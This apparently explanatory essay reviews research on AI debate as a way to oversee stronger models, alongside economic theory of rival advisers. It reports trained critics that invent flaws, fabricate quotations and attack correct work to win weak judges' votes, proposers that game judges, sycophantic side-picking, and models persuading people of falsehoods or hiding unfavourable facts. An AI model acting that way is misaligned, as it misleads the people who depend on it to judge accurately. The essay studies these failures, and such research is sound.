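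Bob often conceded early in training, but the reward led him to do so only rarely by the end. Kenton and colleagues tried another prompt that told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice's solution, and training led to the same behaviour. Under either prompt, Bob pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also exaggerated the importance of harmless ambiguities in the wording of problems.

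IBM's *When AI competes, truth may become a bargaining chip* reports a similar result from a Stanford study of persuasion. Pairs of models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for a simulated audience, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the winning texts. In the election task, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%, even though the models were instructed to stick to the facts. The models did not answer each other, so neither could gain by exposing the other's falsehoods.

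A reward can also override an instruction to mislead. Kenton and colleagues told Alice to hide a subtle mistake in her solution and finish with a wrong answer. Her accuracy started much lower than under the normal prompt, but training raised it to about the same peak, with or without Bob. At first she sometimes revealed the instruction, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later she ignored it and solved the problems. Kenton and colleagues guess that solving a problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

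Bob did not improve in the same way. In a run with a weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told both players to mislead, and Bob's prompt asked him to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. He invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and training did not stop this. That is less surprising given that his reward partly favored what the prompt asked for. Defending a wrong solution loses Bob votes, but attacking a correct one can win him votes. The judge's verdicts became less reliable as a result. Oddly, Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

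Kenton and colleagues call prompted misbehaviour a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct. Even in this mild case, Alice needed many updates to learn to disregard her prompt, about a fifth of the training steps in one run without a critic. A staged debate involves no training, so an adviser that loses while defending the false side learns nothing from it.

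### Whether Bob has to learn as well

Kenton and colleagues conclude that training Bob, the critic, alongside Alice is essential. They base this on preliminary runs that the paper mentions only briefly. In those runs, they tried the simpler method of training Alice while keeping the critic's weights frozen, and the results were similar to those without any critic, or worse.

A plausible reason is that the source of reward stays fixed when neither the judge nor the critic learns. In their post, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws, however intelligent that source is. When Bob learns too, an approach that beats him early in training may stop working later.

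This result is about a frozen critic's value to training, and it doesn't establish how much the same critic could help someone reading a single debate. When a committee prompts an AI adviser to attack an analysis, that adviser is also a frozen critic. It may still find the double count, because the adviser defending the analysis hasn't spent thousands of rounds learning what the critic tends to miss.

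Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 2026. They found that a prompted critic helps, but that making the critic better at winning has no measurable further benefit. However, they used best-of-n selection instead of training models. In this method, a model writes many answers, n are drawn at random with replacement, and the judge's favourite of those n is kept. If N answers are ranked by the judge's preference, with position N the favourite, the answer in position k is selected with probability (k/N)^n − ((k−1)/N)^n. With 50 answers, increasing n from 1 to 10 raises the top answer's chance of selection from 2% to about 18%. The same procedure works for critiques, except that it keeps the critique that most damages the proposer.

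Selecting outputs can put pressure on the proposer or the critic separately. Arcadia Alignment tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main debater and weaker open models as judges, on 28 questions from a coding test, a set of formal proofs and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On the coding questions, choosing the solutions the judge liked best raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so selection alone produced judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the most effective critiques made essentially no further difference on any of the three tasks. A rebuttal by the proposer helped with code and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs.

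The two results could both be right. Selection starts afresh on every question, so getting a flawed solution past the critic on one question doesn't help the proposer on the next. In training, Alice faces the same frozen critic repeatedly and can learn weaknesses that recur on every problem. A fixed critic might therefore help at first but stop helping as Alice adapts. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect this kind of learning across questions, and that its sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic. Its critics also had no hidden scratchpad. They often raised several unfounded objections before a valid one, by which time the judge had reason to doubt them.

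### Better answers and worse arguments

Wells and colleagues did train both players, and their results show most clearly how the answer and the criticism can diverge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, and the questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. In one format, the critic replied once to the proposed solution. In a longer one, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then replied again.

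When the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than the debaters, debate training raised the accuracy of proposed solutions more than training without a critic, but less than training with the true answers. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' model, the methods performed about equally well. That judge was almost perfect at the start, so there was little a critic could improve.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to argue against solutions whether or not they were correct. In the longer format, it would often agree with the solution at first, then argue against it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps with the smaller judge, the verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because the judge was rejecting correct solutions. Yet the solutions kept improving, which is possible because the training compares each reward with a group average.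 If correct solutions win 20% of the votes and wrong ones 5%, the proposer still gains by being correct, even though it usually loses.

The results are preliminary. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the team spent more effort improving the debate prompts than those for the comparison without a critic.

Bob, the critic, can learn to recognise the truth, so an inability to do so doesn't explain his false attacks. Kenton and colleagues ran a separate test in which they kept the solver fixed and trained Bob using the answer key. He learned to say whether a solution was correct when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict, or its votes too noisy for Bob to learn from. Fixing Bob's incentives may therefore not be enough to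 make him useful, because he also needs a judge that can be persuaded by correct arguments.

### When training doesn't get started

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, in which Alice splits a claim into smaller ones and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. The task was multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models checked the smaller claims. Alice and Bob both started as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a very small language model.

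Bob's training used the Brier score, the squared difference between his estimate and the truth (1 or 0). Always saying 50% gives a penalty of 0.25 per claim. His scores fluctuated without steadily improving, and his accuracy hovered around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative. By one measure, her behaviour hardly moved away from the original model's, so she had learned almost nothing. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob's guesses were close to 50%.

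According to the abstract, the players converged on degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but a player that barely changes can't have learned to exploit anything. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but this is hard to judge because the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and noisy checking by the larger models. Alice's weights changed only once every five rounds, so the 100 rounds planned for the smallest model allowed at most 20 updates. The experiment shows that a model won't necessarily learn from a reward with the right incentives, but it provides little evidence about how the protocol would work with players capable of playing it.

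### An earlier gain in the judge's accuracy

Earlier research on debate training measured its effect on judges rather than on the trained models. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested whether a judge decides more accurately after reading debates between trained debaters. Two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model argued for assigned answers to a question about a short story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could see only the passages they quoted.

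Training the debaters made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate. The same effort spent on training for consultancy, in which one model argues alone, did not improve accuracy. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before training, while trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' skill also carried over to another judge, GPT-4o, much better than the consultants' did.

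The debaters' replies to each other seemed to make little difference. Across all stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two opposing cases, each written without seeing the other. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing evidence for both sides. Because the sides were fixed, half of the training taught models to defend a wrong answer. Although this design could improve the judge's verdict, it couldn't teach a model to choose a better answer.

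### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Task | Judge | Critic | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Hard mathematics | Weaker model that reasons at length | Trained, up to 150 words | Better answers and a more reliable judge |
| Wells and colleagues | Easier mathematics | Much smaller model, or the debaters' own model | Trained, with the last word | Better answers and a less reliable judge |
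| Arcadia Alignment | Code, proofs and puzzles | Weaker models giving a one-word verdict | Prompted, then selected | A critic helps, and a stronger one adds nothing measurable |
| Guan and Hou | Reading comprehension | Larger models checking small claims | Estimates probabilities | Almost no learning |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Reading comprehension | Model that can't see the text | Opponent with an assigned side | Judge about 4 points more accurate |

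The two mathematics experiments differ in the difficulty of their problems. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model in the other experiment could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions correctly. If 90% of solutions are right, a critic that attacks only real errors has nothing to criticize in those cases, and almost all the additional reward it could gain would come from attacking correct work. On harder problems, a critic can gain more reward by looking for real mistakes.

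The effects of training also depend on the judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened theirs by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob then mostly bluffed, making up quotations from Alice's solution even though the judge could see the solution. Giving Alice a turn to reply made up for much of the damage, bringing her accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the stronger judge also came to accept the false attacks, but more slowly.

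*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reaches a compatible conclusion from debates without training. Debate helped there only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims.

Word limits on the critic probably explain some of the rest. Kenton and colleagues limited Bob to 150 words, while the critic in the other mathematics experiment could write several hundred words per turn. Their runs without a limit still ended much worse than that experiment, so length can't be the whole explanation. Separating the effects of task difficulty, judge strength and critique length would require varying them one at a time, which no one has yet done.

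Both mathematics experiments show that debate training can improve the answer Alice gives, at least when the question has a definite solution and the judge is weaker than the solver. Neither shows that the training makes the arguments honest. Arnesen and colleagues come closest to showing this, because their debaters learned to quote more evidence, but the debaters did so for false answers as well as true ones.

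This may be acceptable to a developer. Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only Alice's first response once the model is in use, and to discard everything else. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as he can whatever the facts, and they regard the protocol as working correctly even if he lies. They are less happy that in practice he wrote in capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against a "catastrophic" flaw. An official who reads a debate between models trained this way would be relying on Bob's half of the transcript, which the developers had intended to discard.

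## How general-purpose models behave when told to debate

The general-purpose models that a committee can subscribe to for advice have probably never been trained through debate, so they haven't been rewarded for bluffing or for exposing a bluff. Their behaviour in a staged debate comes from the prompt and from habits formed in their other training.

### An instruction to win

Rewarding a model for winning over thousands of debates can teach it tactics that nobody described to it. A model that is only told to win relies on what it already does. So if the adviser defending the flood barrier loses because its opponent quotes the appendix, it will probably defend the double count in much the same way when the next committee sets up the same debate.

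In the DeepMind experiment, training on the verdicts led Bob to stop conceding, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. A general-purpose model told to debate isn't trained on the verdicts, so its behavior depends on the prompt, the human arguments it learned to imitate, and the habits it picked up from being trained as a chatbot.

This behaviour comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Developers want models to be both helpful and truthful, but these aims can conflict when a model is told to defend a false position, since helpfulness favours following the prompt and truthfulness favours giving the position up. Training on people's approval also makes models more inclined to agree with whoever is in the conversation. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), drawing on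 earlier research, attributes models' conformity largely to RLHF, because it discourages confrontational or dissenting replies.

Models also seem to argue less persistently than people when they write alone. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared the structure of essays by people and models on matters of public debate. In one set of comparisons, human writers followed a paragraph of rebuttal with another 21.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for models. Models moved straight from supporting a position to proposing a solution in 29.4% of cases, compared with 12.3% for people. The writers had no opponent, so the essays show a default style that a prompt to attack might change.

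### Drifting into agreement

If the organiser doesn't assign sides, two models may end up agreeing. This could be because one found the other's error, or because one gave way for no good reason. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) calls the second case sycophancy between debaters, and its definition includes abandoning a correct answer to match another debater's wrong one.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tried to separate these causes. They had five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer multiple-choice questions independently. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

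About 37% of answers changed when a copy of the model reconsidered alone. So when an adviser changes its position after its opponent speaks, the opponent's argument may not be the cause. Among the answers that didn't change, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer when the model saw the other copies' answers without their reasoning. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

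Seeing the others' reasoning did not make the copies' switches much more accurate. In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer until it read the others' arguments, then adopted one of theirs. It went from wrong to right 146 times and from right to wrong 166 times. A majority vote of the five copies was correct on 77.35% of all the questions after they read one another's reasoning, the same as when each had reconsidered alone, and the exchange used 57% more tokens (the units of text that models process).

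Some of these results are encouraging for debate. After adjusting for how many copies were on each side, Hao and colleagues found that models were more likely to correct an error than to pick one up when at least one other copy had the right answer. But accuracy depended heavily on how many peers were right. In a further test with four artificial peers, it was 14.0% when one peer was right, 61.2% when two were, and 89.2% when three were. These figures should be applied carefully, because a committee with two advisers has no majority for either to follow, and because models differ. The share of answers that changed on reconsideration alone ranged from about 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

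### Keeping the debaters apart

Two debaters assigned opposite sides can still say much the same thing. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* therefore required each debater to follow one coherent line of argument throughout. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the requirement was meant to reduce the risk that models tuned to be truthful would converge on the same position in different words.

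In one of the paper's examples, the true statement is that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it focused on exploratory research. A debater with the false statement could avoid a real disagreement by interpreting "exploratory research" so loosely that it fits a world in which supersonic airliners were already flying. Under the rule, it has to argue in line with a broader false claim, that such aircraft never existed. The debaters then disagree about something definite, so the judge has a real choice. The paper presents convergence as a risk that the rule guards against, but doesn't report how often it happens without the rule.

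Something similar could happen with the flood barrier. The adviser that has to argue the barrier is worth its cost might fall back on saying that it would bring substantial benefits, which is true and which the other adviser has no reason to deny. The committee would read a polite and accurate discussion without learning whether 350 million or 500 million is the right figure. A consistency rule would prevent this, but only by making one adviser keep defending the wrong figure.

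### Who chooses the sides

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, each debater picks its own answer, so none has to lie. An organiser using a general-purpose model can also let it pick its answer, but the model lacks the training that is supposed to make it choose well.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested which side such models choose to defend. They put 300 moral and other contested questions to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They repeated and paraphrased each question, and kept the 145 on which the models took consistent positions. They then described to a model a judge who was likely to hold the opposite view, told the model it would have to persuade that judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that had put duty ahead of retribution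 might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

The models tended to choose the judge's apparent view over their own earlier one. This may be sycophancy, but it is also a sensible way to win, since people are easier to persuade of something they already believe. The two explanations are hard to distinguish from this experiment, and the result could be equally bad for a committee either way. If the prompt reveals that the chair wants the barrier, both advisers might choose to support it, and the committee would learn little about the barrier's merits from their agreement.

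The choice did not even suit the models' strengths. In the debates, which were judged by a model told to be objective, debaters won more often when they defended the position they had consistently taken beforehand. But when another model compared arguments directly, it rated those that went against the writer's own position as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. So a committee can't tell from how polished an argument is whether the adviser would give the same answer if asked plainly. Because these questions had no agreed right answers, the study can't show whether the debaters' own positions were more accurate.

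Experiments with factual questions show how well a model argues for something false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was a general-purpose model, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, whose prompt told it to be persuasive and allowed it to make false statements. Each conversation was between one person and one model, so there was no second model to object.

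The model conceded in 8.0% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a true one. This suggests that a concession is strong evidence about which side is right, and that a prompt forbidding concessions loses that evidence. A committee can't count on getting a concession, though, because the model kept defending the false answer in the other 92% of cases. Concessions also depended heavily on the question, and a single question accounted for 48% of them.

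When the model didn't concede, it was often convincing. In the first experiment, students discussed a question they were unsure about, and the model won them over 82% of the time with a false answer and 76% with a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. The fourth experiment used questions on which people were about 90% confident, after Jones and colleagues had removed the six on which the model conceded most. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. Arguing for the truth seems to help a model somewhat when the listener starts out confident, but less reliably than the theory of debate requires.

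### Errors that both advisers share

The adviser opposing the barrier can point out the double count only if it detects it. Using a different company's model as the opponent helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with only about 13% expected by chance, because most questions had ten options.

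Having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, after Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy and other features. More accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

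These figures cover only the questions that both models get wrong, so they don't mean that a rival repeats an adviser's mistake 60% of the time. Suppose two advisers each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They are both wrong on 12, and on 8 of those they give the same wrong answer. Each adviser then repeats 8 of the other's 20 mistakes, or 40%.

| What to measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
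| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Same wrong answer when at least one is wrong | 8 of 28 | 29% |
| Second adviser repeats the first one's error | 8 of 20 | 40% |

Kim and colleagues used the first measure. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the second, counting over repeated answers to difficult science questions. The committee mostly needs the third. In this example, the rival is useful because it would disagree with 60% of the first adviser's errors. But both advisers would be wrong on 12 questions, compared with about 4 if their errors were independent, so the committee should not treat their agreement as two separate confirmations.

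*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. On one of them every model chose the same option, and on six more all but one did. Some of this agreement came from flaws in the test rather than from the models. The models in both studies are older than those available in 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes overall, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives no reason to expect their remaining mistakes to be more varied.

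Answering the same question is also different from checking someone's argument. Kim and colleagues tested a simple kind of checking, in which one model's answers served as the key for grading other models. This method passed a wrong answer whenever both models had made the same mistake. An adviser whose job is to attack the cost-benefit analysis might do better, because it looks for faults in a table that it would otherwise have accepted. Nobody seems to have measured how often general-purpose models overlook errors in an opponent's argument. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) gives one discouraging example, in which a debating system argued for the same side as the person it was meant to oppose. Human annotators failed its reply on all four criteria, while six leading models, acting as judges, all passed it on all four.

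Mixing models can still help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also tested panels of seven models that read a debate and then discussed it. Their prompts gave some members a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, members in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of models from several developers, minority members were instead more likely to give up a wrong answer (27.8%) than a correct one (11.1%). The prompts also gave members of the mixed panels different personas, which may explain part of the improvement.

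### Persuasive without debate training

General-purpose models are nonetheless strong debaters in front of a human audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The researchers did not train them for the task, and for political topics simply prompted them to persuade by providing information.

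In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or a model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

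Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the source of the advantage. They had the AI coach 43 of the debaters it had beaten, but those debaters were still 4.1 points behind. The models' advantage over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers limited the models to about 50 words a message, down from almost 300, and made them wait about a minute and a half before replying. These restrictions cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely.

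The number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied. When the researchers contacted participants again, after a median of ten months, the models' influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this fading would not help a committee that votes the same afternoon.

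A staged debate provides an opponent to dispute the claims, and these participants had none. The influence of two equally fluent advisers might cancel out. But an opponent that has to answer 37 claims within a word limit will leave most of them unanswered, and the committee may count those as points for the other side. Limiting both advisers to a few claims per turn would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't make the remaining claims more accurate.

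### Whether the untrained adviser is safer

A model without debate training may still be the better adviser. Unlike the critics in the mathematics experiments, it hasn't learned from a judge's verdicts to attack correct work. If its developer has trained it to be honest, it may admit that the repair bills appear twice, and the committee would learn more from that admission than from a skilful defence. The concessions that Jones and colleagues recorded are consistent with this, since all but one came from a model defending a false claim.

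But a prompt that assigns a side and forbids conceding can work against the model's honesty. Jones and colleagues told their model that it could say false things and that participants had consented to temporary deception. Their results show that a model trained to be honest may still mislead people when the prompt gives it a reason to, but not how often it would do so without that permission. The case for the untrained adviser is therefore strongest when the committee asks it plainly what it thinks, or lets it choose its side without hinting at the answer the committee hopes for.

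Arnesen and colleagues' debate training did, however, help a judge who couldn't read the source, and it led the debaters to quote more. A committee without access to the documents might also benefit from debate-trained advisers. Extra quotations would help less if the committee already had the whole cost-benefit analysis, and an adviser that had learned to dispute a correct objection could do more harm.

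## Whether rivalry between interested advisers brings out the truth

Debate training tries to set rewards so that AI systems do better by being honest. Economists have studied advisers who need no such training because they already want opposite things. If each adviser shows the decision maker whatever helps its own side, the truth may come out even though neither is trying to tell it. For an official who can't train the advisers, this is the best theoretical argument for staging a debate.

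### Documents that advisers can withhold but not forge

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers advisers who try to influence a decision by providing verifiable information. They can withhold facts but can't pass off a falsehood as true. They already have their evidence, so the paper doesn't consider the effort of finding it.

Suppose the committee's analysis still puts the benefits of the flood barrier at 500 million, against a cost of 400 million. Two advisers each hold the same three documents, which the committee hasn't seen:

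- An appendix shows that the analysis counts 150 million in repair bills twice.
- A survey shows that the barrier would also protect a hospital, which adds 40 million.
- A soil report shows that it would protect fewer streets than planned, which takes 40 million off.

Together they bring the benefits to 350 million, so the barrier isn't worth building. The committee takes whatever it sees at face value.

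| What the advisers want | Documents they show | Benefits, in millions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite outcomes | All three | 350 | Reject |
| Both want the barrier | Hospital survey | 540 | Build |
| Neither has a stake | Perhaps the survey and the soil report | 500 | Build |

When the advisers want opposite outcomes, one produces the survey and the other the appendix and the soil report. Neither has to be honest, and the committee doesn't have to know which documents exist. When both want the barrier, the appendix and the soil report stay hidden. Advisers with no stake are harder to predict. They might hand over all three documents, since they have no reason to hide any, but they also have no reason to make sure the committee sees the important one. In the table, each mentions one document and nobody mentions the appendix.

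Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition behind this result. Whatever the facts turn out to be, at least one adviser must want the decision maker to know them. Two advisers can disagree and still fail this test. If the committee asks which of two sites is better for the barrier, and each adviser favours a different one, both will leave out a document showing that the barrier isn't worth its cost at either site, because it helps neither of them.

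A shrewd committee might not need a second adviser. If it knows that the adviser for the barrier has the appendix and he doesn't produce it, the committee can infer that the appendix hurts the case for the barrier. Any adviser whose document is better than the committee fears then gains by showing it, until only the worst documents stay hidden and the committee can guess what they contain. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between advisers may be unnecessary when the decision maker is this sophisticated and well informed. When the decision maker is neither sophisticated nor well informed, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

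That last finding makes the theory attractive for staged debate, because rivalry can partly replace expertise that the committee lacks. The theory also requires much less of the advisers than the equilibrium that self-play is supposed to find, since each adviser only has to recognise which documents help its side and show them.

### When an adviser may have nothing to show

Silence is harder to interpret if an adviser might not have the document. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) compares an adversarial procedure, in which opposing parties make their cases to an impartial arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. He attributes this to the burden of proof, which an adversarial procedure can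 place where it draws out the most information.

A simplified example shows how the burden of proof helps. Suppose the barrier is equally likely to be worth building or not, and one engineering test settles which. The adviser for the barrier has an 80% chance of having the test result, and the adviser against it has a 20% chance. Each shows the result only if it supports their side.

The committee hears nothing 20% of the time if the barrier is worth building, because its supporter lacks the result that often, and 80% of the time if it isn't. Silence is therefore evidence against the barrier, and the committee should reject it unless someone proves that it is worth building. The committee will then be wrong only when the barrier is worth building and its supporter can't prove it, which happens 10% of the time. If the committee instead investigated alone, with a 50% chance of finding the result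 (the average of the two advisers' chances), and guessed when it found nothing, it would be wrong 25% of the time.

In this simple version, though not necessarily in Shin's fuller one, the advantage disappears if each adviser has a 50% chance of having the result. The committee then learns nothing from silence. Two chatbots that have read the same file are in roughly this position, since neither is the obvious choice to bear the burden of proof.

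Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, are less favourable to rivalry. In their model, the parties are better informed than an investigator, but the investigator is neutral. The adversarial court compares the most favourable evidence from each side, while the investigator averages a sample, and neither procedure is always better. Their result suggests that if one AI adviser searches far more studies than the other, its best find will tend to be more extreme, and a committee that compares the two best finds will lean towards that adviser's side.

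*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) connects this kind of problem to AI debate. In many economic settings, a designer loses nothing by considering only rules under which everyone reports honestly. The paper explains that this can fail when the truth limits what each party can do, as it does when advisers can't forge documents. The designer then has to work out which rule for picking a winner is best, and choosing whoever sounded more convincing is unlikely to be the answer.

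### Paying advisers to search

In the models so far, advisers get their evidence without effort. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will find it. Their advisers have no prior interest in the decision and respond to pay. The decision maker can't observe how hard they search and can tie their pay only to the decision. The evidence is hard, meaning an adviser can't invent it.

Suppose a day's search has a 30% chance of finding a strong argument for the barrier, and another day's search has an independent 30% chance of finding one against it. If the committee hears only one argument, it follows that argument. If it hears both or neither, it postpones the decision.

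A single investigator who gets a bonus whenever the committee reaches a decision has a 30% chance of earning it after searching one side for a day. Searching the other side as well raises the chance only to 42%, because opposing findings cancel out. The second day adds just 12 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 8.3 times the cost of a day's work to make that day worthwhile. If two advocates instead search one side each, and each gets a bonus only if its own side prevails, each has a 21% chance of winning. A bonus of 4.8 times the daily cost is then enough, and the committee expects to pay the equivalent of 2 days' work instead of 3.5. If each search had a 50% chance of success, no bonus would persuade the single investigator to do both.

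The investigator would also be tempted to hide evidence, because after finding arguments on both sides it could earn the bonus by suppressing one of them. An advocate can suppress evidence against its own side too, but the other advocate is looking for that evidence.

A difference of opinion can replace some of the pay needed to motivate an adviser. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser who has the same goals as the decision maker but different beliefs about the facts. The more their beliefs differ, the harder the adviser works to find evidence, but the less of it the adviser reveals. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision maker should choose someone who disagrees at least somewhat. Their result concerns a single adviser, with no rival to reveal what that adviser withholds.

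### Claims that nobody can check

All of this depends on hard evidence, which *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) removes. Its two experts already know the true state of affairs, but the decision maker can't verify anything they say. Each expert has a known bias, meaning its preferred action is somewhat higher or lower than the best one for the decision maker.

The starting point is an older result about a single expert. Suppose the right height for the barrier is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 metres. The committee wants exactly the right height, its adviser always wants half a metre more, and each one's loss is the square of the difference between the height built and the height it wants. At most, the adviser can credibly say whether the right height is below or above 1 metre. The committee then builds to the middle of that range, either 0.5 or 2.5 metres. If the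 right height is exactly 1 metre, the adviser wants 1.5, which is halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by lying. The committee can't get a more precise figure because the adviser would exaggerate it. If the adviser wanted an extra metre instead of half a metre, it couldn't credibly tell the committee anything about the right height.

When two experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both reveals no more than consulting the less biased one alone. Adding an expert with the opposite bias always helps in the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), but the two still don't reveal everything when each speaks only once. Allowing rebuttal can bring out all the information. In the 1999 version, however, two extremists reveal nothing, whether the decision maker consults them separately or together.

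A debate with assigned sides comes close to this case. In the height example, the adviser wants a taller barrier but would still dislike one that was much too tall, so it shares some of the committee's interest in getting the height right. An adviser whose only goal is to win a vote for the barrier has no such shared interest. It would make any uncheckable claim that raised the chance of the committee building, whether or not the claim was true, and a committee that understood this would ignore the claim. The sharp opposition that helps in Milgrom and Roberts's model is therefore useless, or worse, when the committee can't check what the advisers say.

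Other models give less bleak results. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari cite a 2002 result by Battaglini in which consulting several advisers helps even though nobody can verify what they say. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, consider parties who can misrepresent evidence, but only at a cost. Vaccari (2023) also studies two equally informed advisers with opposed interests who can misreport, and finds that only part of the information comes out. Most policy debates probably fall in this middle ground.

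### Whether an AI adviser has a stake

A general-purpose model has no obvious stake in the flood barrier. It earns no fee, won't live behind the barrier, and won't have its weights changed by the committee's verdict. The two advisers oppose each other only because they were prompted to.

A model that is only told to win may still behave much like one with an interest in winning. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had already trained models play a persuasion game. A sender model was given the full details of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and wrote a message to a receiver model, which had to infer those details. The sender's score rose if the receiver overestimated certain qualities, and fell if a check exposed a false claim. The scores could influence the sender only through their description in the prompt.

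Mahmud and colleagues also varied how much the receiver could check, using Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing, the sender fabricated and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped fabricating but left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with automatic checking and least accurate with none. The sender behaved roughly as an interested adviser would in the economic models. A rival with an interest in revealing the omitted facts would be the natural remedy, but the game had only one sender, so the experiment can't show whether a second model would have revealed them.

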